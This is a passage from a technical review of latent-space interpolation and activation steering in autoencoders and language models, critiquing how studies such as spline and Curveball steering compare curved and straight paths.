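| Angle between the points | Radius of the chord's midpoint | Arc length divided by chord length |
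|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.57 |

At 60 degrees the two paths are hard to tell apart, so a useful comparison needs endpoints that are far apart along the curve.

A one-number code also has to break the circle somewhere. If the break is at 180 degrees, points at 170 and 190 degrees are close together on the circle but at opposite ends of the code. Latent interpolation between them goes 340 degrees around the circle, 17 times the length of the chord.

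A two-number code avoids the break, but if the codes lie on a circle, the straight line between two of them crosses the interior, where the decoder had no training data. The decoded path might then follow the arc, the chord or neither. A longer code can therefore improve reconstruction while making interpolation worse.

### Matching the endpoints

The decoded path runs from p(q(a)) to p(q(b)) instead of from a to b, so it misses each activation by that activation's reconstruction error, which can be large. In the earlier example of a unit circle with noise of variance 0.01 in each of 100 dimensions, this error is typically about as long as the circle's radius.

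Comparing this path with the chord from a to b mixes two effects, because the autoencoder both removes noise and bends the path. A fairer baseline is the chord between the decoded endpoints, (1 − t)p(q(a)) + tp(q(b)), because the autoencoder has removed noise from those endpoints too.

Another option is to add back the reconstruction errors, rₐ = a − p(q(a)) and r_b = b − p(q(b)). The path g(t) + (1 − t)rₐ + tr_b starts exactly at a and ends at b. At each t, its distance from the original chord equals the distance between the decoded path and the straight chord joining the decoded endpoints, so both corrections isolate the same bend.

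### Scoring the points in between

One common score is the distance from each point on the path to the nearest real activations. This score favours points with little noise. In the noisy circle example, the average squared distance between two real activations at the same angle is about 2, because the noise in each has a total variance of 1. The average squared distance from a decoded point on the clean circle to real activations at its angle is about 1.

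The midpoint of the original chord is also closer, on average, to activations at the same angle than a real activation is. When the endpoints are 60 degrees apart, its average squared distance from those activations is about 1.52, because averaging the endpoints halves their noise and passing inside the arc adds only 0.02. The midpoint becomes farther away than a real activation only when the endpoints are about 146 degrees apart. At 60 degrees, the decoded path's average squared distance is 0.52 lower than the original chord's but only 0.02 lower than that of the chord between the decoded endpoints, so nearly all of its apparent advantage comes from removing noise.

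*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a straight step with a step through the code of polynomial kernel PCA, using artificial data made of patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. It scores each method by how close the result is to the nearest training points. On the most curved spheres, the kernel method ended up about three times closer. But that method decodes by taking a weighted average of training points, then adding the part of the original activation that kernel PCA had missed. Its result can't move far from the data however large the step, whereas a straight step can, so the score partly reflects how far each method moved.

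A second score is the probability density along the path, estimated by a separate model fitted to the activations. High density can be misleading because the densest region can be unlike any real sample. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the log density falls by half the squared distance from the mean. That squared distance is about 100 for a typical sample but about 50 for the midpoint of two independent samples. The midpoint's log density is therefore about 25 higher, although hardly any real sample lies so close to the mean. A better test is whether points on the path have densities in the same range as held-out activations.

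The comparison also depends on the density model. A Gaussian fitted to points on a circle has its highest density at the empty centre, so a chord would score higher than a path along the circle. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) designs curves to follow the high-density regions a generative model has learned, and reports that they pass through regions of higher likelihood than the baselines do. This confirms that the method works as designed, but points with high likelihood don't necessarily look like typical data.

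The most direct test uses held-out intermediate points. For the character count, a researcher could train the autoencoder without any activations for counts from 41 to 59, interpolate between the averages for 40 and 60, and check how close each path comes to the real average for 50. The test requires a concept with real intermediate values, so it wouldn't work for weekdays.

The comparison also requires a rule for matching points on the path to real values. The halfway point of the code needn't correspond to a count of 50, because equally accurate codes can trace the same curve at different speeds. Comparing the point at t = 0.5 with a count of 50 can therefore penalise a path with the right shape. Using the closest point anywhere on the path avoids this, but it favours long, winding paths, which have more chances to pass near the target. Matching points by the fraction of the path's length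 travelled is a reasonable compromise, since it removes the effect of speed without searching the whole path for the closest point.

The straight chord is always the shortest path through activation space, so path length can't show whether latent interpolation is better. A longer decoded path may follow real curvature in the activations, or it may just take an unnecessary detour. Length is more useful for comparing different paths on the decoder's surface.

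The autoencoder's own reconstruction error is the one score to avoid altogether, because decoded points lie on the decoder's surface and the autoencoder can usually reproduce them almost exactly, whether or not the language model has any activations there. Suppose an autoencoder has fitted a ring to a round Gaussian cloud. A path along the ring has no reconstruction error, while a chord through the centre has an error of 1.25 standard deviations there, even though the data are densest at that point.

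### Unrealistic midpoints

*Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) tested latent interpolation on images for which the correct interpolation was known. Each 32×32-pixel image showed a 16-pixel line from the centre at some angle, so the images formed a closed loop. A perfect interpolation between two images rotates the line steadily in the shorter direction. The straight chord between them fades one line out while the other fades in, producing images with two faint lines.

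They measured the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between each image on the path and the nearest true line image. A path that stays at the first line and then jumps to the second could also score well on this, so they added a second score for smoothness. It is the largest change in angle between successive images, as a share of the total change, minus the share it would have if all the changes were equal. Both scores are zero for a perfect path.

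The plain bottleneck autoencoder had the worst distance score of the seven types tested, and its intermediate images were typically unrealistic. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a distribution over codes and pushes the codes toward a standard Gaussian, produced realistic intermediate images, but its lines didn't rotate smoothly or by a short route. An adversarial autoencoder, which trains a second network to help make the codes follow a chosen distribution, rotated the line more smoothly, with a smoothness score of 0.14, but its images got worse in the middle. An autoencoder with dropout, which randomly removes parts of the code during training, tended to jump from one line to the other and had a smoothness score of 0.74.

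All of these autoencoders used 64 numbers to encode a loop with an intrinsic dimension of 1. The codes of real images probably occupy only a small part of the 64-dimensional space, as in the example of the two-number circle. The straight line between two codes can leave that part, and the reconstruction loss doesn't constrain the decoder's output outside it.

Berthelot and colleagues added a term to the loss to control it. A "critic" network is trained to estimate from a decoded image how much of each code went into the mixture, while the autoencoder is trained to make every mixture look unmixed. This gave the best results on both scores, though the path sometimes took the longer route. The method can make intermediate points look realistic, but it can't show that the data form a continuous curve. If the data fall into separate clusters, a path can look realistic everywhere only by crossing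 the gaps very quickly.

On photographs and handwritten digits, the researchers didn't know the right path, so they had to judge the results by eye. The plain autoencoder was the most likely to fade one image into the other. Activations are harder to judge, because nobody can tell whether a list of 4,096 numbers is realistic by looking at it.

### Measuring length through the decoder

Distances between codes are a poor guide to distances between activations. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) point out that code distances "lack physical units" and depend on details of the network, so they measure each step between codes by how far it moves the decoder's output.

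Let J be the decoder's Jacobian at the code z, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each code number. A tiny step dz in the code moves the output by J dz. The squared length of that movement is

‖J dz‖² = (J dz)ᵀ(J dz) = dzᵀ(JᵀJ) dz

The matrix G(z) = JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries the ordinary measure of length in activation space back to the code. Under this metric, the length of a path z(t) is ∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ G(z(t)) z′(t)) dt. If G is the same everywhere, straight lines in the code decode to geodesics on the decoder's surface. If G varies, a curved path can be shorter than the straight one if it passes through codes where each step moves the output less.

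For the parabola decoder p(z) = (z, z²), J is the column (1, 2z) and G is 1 + 4z². The same small step in the code moves the output 2.2 times as far at z = 1 as at z = 0. Because the code is a single number, there is only one path between two codes, so latent interpolation still follows the geodesic, but at an uneven speed.

When the code has two numbers, latent interpolation can follow a curved path instead of the geodesic, even when the data are flat. Suppose the data fill a flat disc and the code stores each point's radius r and angle θ, so the decoder is p(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ). Then G has 1 and r² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Between two points a quarter-turn apart on the edge of a unit disc, a straight line in the code traces an arc of length 1.57, while the geodesic is the chord, with length 1.41.

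Unlike the latent path, the geodesic between two decoded points doesn't depend on which code the autoencoder learned. If we relabel the code smoothly and adjust the decoder to match, G changes so that every length on the surface stays the same.

This requires the decoder to be smooth enough to have a Jacobian, so Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, use ELU, which is smoother than ReLU and has no kink. To find a geodesic, they place codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T on the straight line between two endpoints, then adjust all but the endpoints to reduce the sum of squared steps between decoded points, Σ‖p(zᵢ₊₁) − p(zᵢ)‖². Each adjustment moves a decoded point towards the midpoint of its neighbours as far as the surface allows. Minimising squared steps instead of total length also spaces the points evenly.

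### Geodesics in image models

Arvanitidis and colleagues studied VAEs whose decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each pixel. A sample is μ(z) plus σ(z) times random noise. When they averaged the pullback metric over the noise, the cross terms cancelled, leaving

G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. The paper describes the second term as large where the decoder is uncertain. Strictly, it is large where the uncertainty changes quickly, such as at the edge of the training data, where it forms a "wall" that shortest paths tend to avoid.

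Ordinary networks estimated σ poorly in regions without data, so the researchers replaced them with one that makes σ grow with distance from the training codes. They then clustered handwritten digits using either geodesic or straight-line distances between codes. Geodesic distances raised the clustering score from 78 to 94 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65 to 81 per cent for 5, 6 and 9, where 100 per cent is a perfect match with the digit labels. Interpolations between 0 and 1 also changed gradually along geodesics but switched abruptly along straight lines.

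The change is more gradual partly by construction, because a geodesic moves at constant speed as measured by G. The clustering result is more informative, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the curvature of the decoder's surface and how much from keeping the path near the data.

Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models*, explain why such walls could matter. VAE training encourages codes to fill the latent space densely, so groups separated by an empty region in the data can end up next to each other in the code. A short straight line in the code can then cross a wide gap in the data. For weekday activations, which form clusters around a ring, this could make the gaps between the days seem much smaller than they are.

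Shao and colleagues, who used only the decoder's mean, found much smaller differences between geodesics and straight lines in the code. They first tested a saddle-shaped surface with height x² − y², where the two paths should differ greatly. On the exact surface, the straight path from (−3, −3) to (3, −3) descends into a valley and climbs out again, and is 19.5 long. A path through the centre of the saddle is 8.5 long. On the surface their VAE learned, the geodesic was about 35 per cent shorter than the decoded straight line. The endpoints were extreme, since we would expect only about six of the 50,000 training points to lie that far from the centre.

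For photographs of faces and house numbers, each encoded as 32 numbers, the geodesics were only slightly shorter than the decoded straight lines. Average faces computed with the two kinds of distance also looked similar. Shao and colleagues concluded that the surfaces were nonlinear but had very little curvature. They noted that they had tested only one type of network on two datasets.

They also checked whether geodesic distances group similar images better than straight-line distances do. The score was one minus the share of total squared distance that falls between images with the same label. For faces, geodesic distances scored 0.778 and straight-line distances 0.764. For house numbers, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021. Random labels would score about 0.752 on the faces and 0.902 on the house numbers, because most pairs of images have different labels. Neither distance grouped the house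 numbers noticeably better than chance, so the house-number scores provide little evidence about which distance is more meaningful.

Shao and colleagues use "curvature" in a narrower sense than the geometry claim about activations does. They point out that a rolled-up sheet of paper has zero curvature in their sense, because rolling doesn't change distances measured along the sheet. A circle also has zero curvature by this standard. Their result means that a straight line in the code is close to the shortest path on the surface, but the chord between two images may still be far from the surface. If the surface is strongly bent, the result supports latent interpolation.

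### The geodesic-to-Euclidean ratio

The ratio of geodesic length to chord length measures how much a surface bends between two points. If both lengths are in the same units, its minimum is 1, for a straight path. The table above gives its values on the unit circle, which stay the same for a larger circle.

Researchers often don't have a formula for the surface, so they estimate distances along it using the shortest route through a graph of neighbouring data points, as Isomap does. These routes are usually too long because they zigzag. On a flat square grid where each point connects to four neighbours, the shortest route between opposite corners is 1.41 times as long as the straight line, even without noise.

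Noise lengthens the route further. For example, if 11 points are evenly spaced on a straight line of length 1 and each is given noise with a total variance of 0.01, the typical step between adjacent points grows from 0.10 to 0.17, while the distance between the ends barely changes. A route through every point is then about 1.7 times as long as the straight line between the ends. If the graph also allows steps that skip a point, the ratio falls to about 1.2, so the result depends on the number of neighbours as well as the shape of the data.

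The problem is worst in high dimensions. In a round Gaussian cloud with thousands of dimensions, all pairs of points are almost equally far apart. A path between two points without a direct connection has at least two steps of nearly that length, so the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is close to 2 or higher, even though the cloud isn't curved.

Raval and colleagues use the pullback metric instead of graphs. They trained several VAEs on language model activations for each of four concepts, such as power-seeking and self-awareness, and computed the ratio for 500 random pairs per concept. Many ratios were far above 1, and the distributions differed between concepts. They take this as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis and as a reason to steer along curved paths.

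However, the two lengths in this ratio have different units. Appendix B of the paper defines the geodesic length with the pullback metric, so it is a length in activation space, while the Euclidean distance ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is a distance between codes. The appendix describes no normalisation that would make them comparable.

A flat decoder can therefore give a ratio far from 1. Suppose p(z) = μ + 5Uz, where U has orthonormal columns. The decoder maps the straight line between any two codes to a straight line, but G is 25 times the identity matrix, so the ratio is 5 for every pair. If the decoder stretches one direction by 5 and another by 1, the ratio ranges from 1 to 5 depending on the direction between the codes.

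This kind of stretching is likely in a VAE. Training pushes the variance of the codes toward 1, so a flat decoder has to stretch each code direction by roughly the standard deviation of the activations along it. Concepts whose activations vary more would then have higher ratios. Both of the paper's findings, the high values and the differences between concepts, could therefore arise without curvature.

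Averaging across VAEs is also a problem. According to the appendix, the VAEs are trained independently, each with its own encoder and decoder, and their metrics are averaged at the same code. But the same code can stand for different activations in different VAEs, so unless the codes are somehow aligned, the average doesn't describe any single surface. The metric in the main text also includes the σ term, which can add length even when the mean decoder is flat.

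Raval and colleagues found that the ratio rose with curvature on their artificial spheres. This suggests that the ratio responds to curvature, but a high value on real activations could still have another cause.

Dividing by the distance between the decoded endpoints, ‖p(z₁) − p(z₂)‖, would fix the units. With only the mean decoder, the ratio would be 1 for the flat decoder above and match the table for a circle. The ratio would still need a control, because an autoencoder that fits a ring to a round Gaussian cloud gives 1.57 for opposite points on the ring. The covariance-matched null would show how much of the measured value arises when the data contain no curve.

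## Interventions along curved and straight paths

A path that stays close to real activations may still have no special effect on the language model, so researchers insert each point of a curved path and a straight one into the model during a forward pass and compare the outputs. In the most thorough test, Wurgaft and colleagues found that curved paths produce more natural outputs. But their curved path passes through an average activation for every intermediate answer, and the straight path usually doesn't, so the improvement may not depend on the curve itself.

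### Steering along a spline

The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on simple addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" There were 49 questions about days, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. The data recorded for each question were the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and the probability of every possible answer, with all unrelated tokens combined into a single "other" category.

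They then fitted a curve to the activations in three steps.

1. Run PCA on the activations for one type of question and keep 64 components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer. The average is that answer's centroid.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every centroid. For days and months, the spline closes into a loop.

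The researchers placed the letters and ages along the spline in their known order. They ordered the days and months by each centroid's angle in the first two principal components, so they didn't have to supply the calendar order.

They fitted a second spline to the outputs, again using the average for each answer. Before fitting it, they replaced each probability with its square root. The squares of these roots add up to one, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The straight-line distance between two points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance.

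To steer the model from one answer to another, the researchers took 50 points along the spline and 50 along the chord between the same two centroids. They inserted each point into the model while it processed 16 prompts. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on along the spline, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the chord. Near the middle of the chord, the "other" category sometimes became more likely than any single day.

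### The naturalness energy

Wurgaft and colleagues score each path by how far its outputs are from the output spline. For an output distribution p and a point q on that spline, the overlap is Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no possible answer. The distance from p to the spline is minus the logarithm of the overlap with the closest q. A path's energy is the sum of these distances, so lower energy means more natural outputs.

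The main text writes the energy as an integral over a path of length one, which would make it an average, but the appendix describes a sum over the 50 points. The sum is more plausible, because an average of 13.49 for ages would mean a typical overlap of about one in 700,000. The typical overlap at each point can be calculated from the energy divided by 50.

| Answers | Energy, spline | Energy, chord | Typical overlap, spline | Typical overlap, chord |
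|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The chord's energy is about 2.8 times the spline's on average, and all four differences are statistically significant. But for days and months, both paths stay very close to natural outputs most of the time. An output split evenly between Monday and Friday has an overlap of about 0.71 with the nearest point on an idealised output curve, which adds 0.35 to the energy. The average chord between two days has less energy across its 50 points than three such outputs would add.

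The energy measures how much of a path produces unusual mixtures of answers, so a low energy doesn't guarantee a gradual change. The energy would be almost zero if the output stayed on Monday for 25 points and on Friday for the next 25, or if the intervention had no effect. It therefore has to be read alongside the order of the answers and the probability of the target at the end.

It can also penalise outputs that the model would produce naturally for other prompts. The output spline passes only through average answers, so an even split between Monday and Friday counts as unnatural, even if a prompt leaves the model uncertain between the two. In another experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain when the number was larger. Each group's centroids formed a separate ring, so the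 natural outputs for weekdays do not all lie on one curve.

### The missing straight segments

The spline has an advantage because it passes through the centroid of every intermediate answer. The Wednesday centroid is the average activation over questions whose answer is Wednesday, and only a few layers remain after the intervention. Inserting this centroid should make the model answer Wednesday, whether the path to it is curved or straight.

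The natural control is a path of straight segments through the same centroids in the same order. If it did as well as the spline, the spline's curvature between centroids wouldn't matter. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this control in the paper or its appendices.

The usefulness of the control depends on the spacing of the centroids. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of a segment between neighbours would be at 0.90 of the radius, while the midpoint of a chord between days three apart would be at 0.22. A path of segments therefore avoids most of the chord's deviation from the circle. With 91 ages, neighbouring centroids should be even closer relative to the whole curve, so the segments and the spline would probably be nearly identical. This makes the large difference in energy for ages weak evidence about the shape of the path between neighbouring ages.

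The existing experiment contains part of this control, because a third of all pairs in a seven-day loop are neighbours, and the chord between neighbours is the straight segment between their centroids. Comparing the energies for these pairs alone would show whether the bend between two days matters, but the published figures are averages over all pairs.

A stronger test would be to fit the spline to only some of the centroids, such as those for every tenth age, and check whether the point halfway between 40 and 50 makes the model answer 45. Straight segments through the same centroids would serve as the comparison. If the spline did better, it would have correctly predicted something about the activations that wasn't used to fit it.

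The two paths also differ in how much of the activation they replace. The spline method changes only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation. The chord method replaces the whole activation with a mixture of two centroids, which removes everything specific to the prompt. This could account for part of the difference in energy, but measuring how much would require running both paths with the same replacement rule.

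### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output spline, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points in the space of the first 32 principal components. It minimised the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and 20 target distributions, averaged over 16 prompts.

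If the activation spline were irrelevant to the output, the search would have no reason to move towards it. To measure whether it did, the researchers compared the resulting path with the activation spline using

R² = 1 − Σ‖xₜ − sₜ‖² / Σ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

where xₜ is a point on the path found by the search, sₜ is the closest point on the spline and x̄ is the average of the xₜ. The paths scored 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. The chords scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24.

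This is better evidence than the forward test, because the search started on the chord and had no access to the activation spline. But like the forward test, the search had to pass through the intermediate answers, since its targets were outputs for Friday and then Saturday. An activation that makes the model answer Friday probably resembles the Friday centroid. Straight segments through the centroids would also score well. On a perfect circle of seven days, they would score 0.99 for a path three days long, compared with 0.19 for the chord.

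The score also ignores some differences between the paths, because the researchers first projected both onto the few directions that contain 99 per cent of the spline path's variance. The path found by the search could be far from the spline path in other directions without lowering its score.

They report a third kind of agreement, between distances along the activation spline and distances along the output spline. The correlation was 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, it fell to 0.89 for days, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Some of the agreement for letters and ages is inevitable. Distance along any curve that passes through the ages in order grows with the number of years between two points, so distances along two such curves would correlate strongly even if their shapes had little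 in common.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the weekday experiment, argues that the match is striking because the two geometries needn't have aligned. That is true in general, but some alignment is likely at layer 28, at the position where the model is about to give its answer. The same match would be more surprising several layers earlier, when more computation remains.

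### A grid and a video model

The same researchers tested a two-dimensional surface by assigning 25 ordinary words to a five-by-five grid. Llama learned which words were neighbours from long random walks over the grid. The researchers then fitted a smooth surface through the 25 centroids. Moving along one direction of the surface changed the predicted row while leaving the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Along straight chords, the predictions again jumped between the endpoints. The fit used each word's true grid position, so the result shows that a surface with these coordinates can control the output, but not that a researcher could have discovered the coordinates from the activations alone.

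The researchers also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video game in which a car tries to climb a hill. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.996. However, the "output" was a set of probabilities that the researchers computed from the distances between an activation and reference points on the activation curve, so the two curves were bound to be related. The decoded video frames are more convincing, because the network produced them itself. The car moved smoothly when the researchers moved the activation along the curve, but near the middle of the chord it looked blurred or had no clear position.

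### Learning the path without labels

The spline method needs labelled answers and a choice between a loop and an open curve. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both requirements with an autoencoder. They train its encoder so that the distance between the codes for two activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for them. The training needs a list of answer tokens, such as the days of the week, but no label for each prompt.

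To find a path, they divide the chord into 50 steps and move the points between its ends to make the path as short as possible. They measure length with the encoder, using a pullback metric like the one described earlier. A step is short if it barely changes the code, so the path should avoid large, unnecessary changes in output.

This autoencoder's code has one number per answer (7 for days, 12 for months, 22 for letters and 91 for ages). PCA needs at most six components to represent seven centroids exactly, so the autoencoder's bottleneck is too wide to show an advantage over PCA.

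Oozeer and colleagues tested it on the same four tasks, also at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their energies are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so the two can't be compared directly. In their test, the chord and the spline share an endpoint and an injection rule, so they have the same target probability at the end.

| Answers | Energy, chord | Energy, spline | Energy, autoencoder | Target probability at the end, chord and spline | Target probability at the end, autoencoder |
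|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The autoencoder's path has much lower energy for days and months, but higher energy for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods have low energy on these larger tasks because they hardly move the model from its original answer. This fits the results for ages, where the autoencoder's path gives the target a probability of 0.785 and the others reach only 0.138. It doesn't explain the results for letters, where all three methods leave the target's probability below 0.08.

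The last two columns can't be evidence for a curved path. All three paths end at the centroid of the target answer, so their shape can't affect the probability there. The difference comes from the injection rule. The chord and the spline change only 64 principal components, while the autoencoder's path replaces all 4,096 numbers. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal, although one of their appendices describes the same rule for every method.

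The obvious control is a chord that also replaces all 4,096 numbers, which the paper leaves for future work. Without it, the lower energy for days and months could also come from the injection rule. The autoencoder's path visited only 14 per cent of the intermediate ages, compared with 95 per cent for the spline, as we might expect if it stays close to the chord.

On the weekday task, Oozeer and colleagues also replaced the encoder with the exact metric, which they computed by differentiating through the remaining layers of the language model. The resulting paths had the same energy to four decimal places and differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. This agreement seems to support the method, but both searches started from the same chord. If neither moved far from it, the paths would agree this closely even if the encoder had learned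 little about the exact metric. Reporting how far each path ended up from the chord would settle the question.

Results from 15 weaker autoencoders also suggest that the injection rule matters. These autoencoders worked in the 64-component space and changed only those components. Seven learned distances computed from activations alone, seven learned distances between outputs, and one learned only to reconstruct its input. On the weekday task, the paths from all 15 had almost exactly the same energy as the chord, and fewer than 6 per cent of the points on them made a weekday the most likely token. Training on outputs was not enough to make the method work. However, the successful autoencoder also had a longer code and an extra loss term, so the injection rule isn't the only possible explanation.

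The chord and the spline share a rule in this experiment, which removes one of the problems with the original comparison. The spline's advantage almost disappears, with an energy slightly lower than the chord's for days, clearly lower for letters, and higher for months and ages. But this isn't a fair replication, because the spline barely worked. It made a weekday the most likely token at only 5 per cent of its points, and made the target the most likely token at the end for only 29 per cent of pairs. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of spline moved the model smoothly from day to day. Differences in the prompts or the model may explain the discrepancy, since Oozeer and colleagues describe their model as the instruction-tuned version in the main text.

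The weekday data are also limited, because the 1,029 prompts are 21 paraphrases of each of only 49 questions. The training set has 823 prompts, which isn't a multiple of 21, so the split can't have kept all the paraphrases of each question together. The validation loss used to decide when to stop training is therefore weak evidence of how the autoencoder would handle a new question.

### Where Curveball wins and loses

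Most traits that people want to steer lack the known order that days and ages have. Raval and colleagues tested their Curveball method on eight such traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Curveball takes a step through the code space of polynomial kernel PCA, while the linear baseline adds a multiple of the difference between the two class means.

For the first four traits in the table, the score is the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait. For the other four, another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 100, and the score is the increase in that rating.

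| Trait | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

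Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. On Llama, the average gain for the four tone traits was 28 points with Curveball and 49 with linear steering.

The large gains on multiple-choice questions are hard to attribute to curvature. A step in the kernel code moves an activation less than a linear step of the same strength, so the best score for each method depends on the range of strengths the researchers tried. Linear steering raised the scores for tone on Phi by 61 to 90 points but the multiple-choice scores by less than three. This might mean that a straight direction can't represent the traits tested by multiple choice, or only that the strengths were too small.

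Curveball's decoder may also explain its benefit. The decoder's output stays near the training activations, so a strong step moves the activation towards real examples of the trait, while a linear step can continue far beyond them. A useful control would be a straight step that stops at the average activation for the trait. If this did as well as Curveball, the benefit would come from the stopping point.

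To explain why Curveball works, Raval and colleagues examined the corrigibility data in Llama, the one multiple-choice case in which linear steering did better. They divided the activations without the trait into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. The researchers take the differences between these vectors and the overall one as evidence that different regions need different directions. But clustering alone can produce such differences. If we cut a round Gaussian cloud into pieces, the vector from each piece to a distant target depends on where the piece lies. Even if the regions were real, steering each in its own straight direction might work as well as following a curve.

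They also suggest a way to predict when Curveball will help. For each trait, they computed the rank correlation between the length of Curveball's step and the distance from an activation to its counterpart with the trait. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the traits on which Curveball did better on both models. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, which fits Curveball's worse result on Llama. But on Phi, Curveball's largest gain was for corrigibility, so a correlation measured on one model may not predict results on another well.

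### Sudden jumps without a curve

Jumps along a chord can come from the path leaving a curved surface, but they can also come from the way a language model turns activations into probabilities. The model gives every token a score, then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose there are only two answers, and the second answer's score minus the first's rises steadily from −10 to 10 along a straight path. The probability of the second answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent within the middle 22 per cent of the path. The output appears to jump, even though the activations move at a constant speed and the scores are a linear function of them.

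The same mechanism can give unrelated tokens most of the probability in the middle of the chord. Suppose Monday's score falls steadily from 10 to 0 along the chord while Friday's rises from 0 to 10. The scores of all the other tokens stay constant, and their combined weight equals that of a single token with a score of 7. At each end, the other tokens have a total probability of about 5 per cent. At the midpoint, Monday and Friday both score 5, and the other tokens' total probability is about 79 per cent. This can happen even if no activations lie on a curve between Monday and Friday.

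The chord skips the days in between only under certain conditions, which a plain circle doesn't meet. Suppose each day has a unit vector, and the model scores a day by the dot product of its vector with the activation. The table gives the scores at the midpoint of the chord from Monday to Thursday for three arrangements of the seven vectors.

| Arrangement of the days | Dot products for days 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart | Score of Monday and Thursday | Score of Tuesday and Wednesday |
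|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a plain circle | 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Only neighbours overlap | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

On the plain circle, the chord passes through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so the most likely answer goes from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, though with less confidence than along the arc. In the other two arrangements, neither Tuesday nor Wednesday has the highest score anywhere on the chord. Under this simple scoring rule, the skipping that Wurgaft and colleagues observed therefore suggests that each day has its own directions outside the plane of the circle.

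In the last arrangement, every pair of days is equally far apart, so there is no weekly order. A spline through the seven vectors in calendar order would still make the answers change in calendar order, and the answers along the chord would still jump. A spline through the days in a shuffled order would make the answers change smoothly in that order. Comparing the real order with shuffled ones, with the output spline following the same order each time, would show how much of the low energy comes from the arrangement of the activations and how much comes from drawing a curve through separate clusters.

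The layers between the intervention and the output can also produce jumps. If they respond in nearly the same way to all activations in a neighbourhood, the output stays almost constant until the path reaches the neighbourhood's edge, then changes quickly. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, can occur along curved paths as well as straight ones. For example, when Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday circle from an early layer, the output changed in steps even though the path followed the circle. A jump therefore shows that the path has crossed a boundary between two responses, but not that it has left the region where real activations lie.

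The shape of the output distribution may be more informative than a jump. Wurgaft and colleagues cite *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that linear steering can fail to control properties of a predicted distribution other than its mean, such as its width. On a plain circle with many closely spaced values, the midpoint of a chord between values 120 degrees apart lies at half the radius, which halves every score. A narrow distribution would therefore become about 1.4 times as wide there, while keeping a single peak at an intermediate value.

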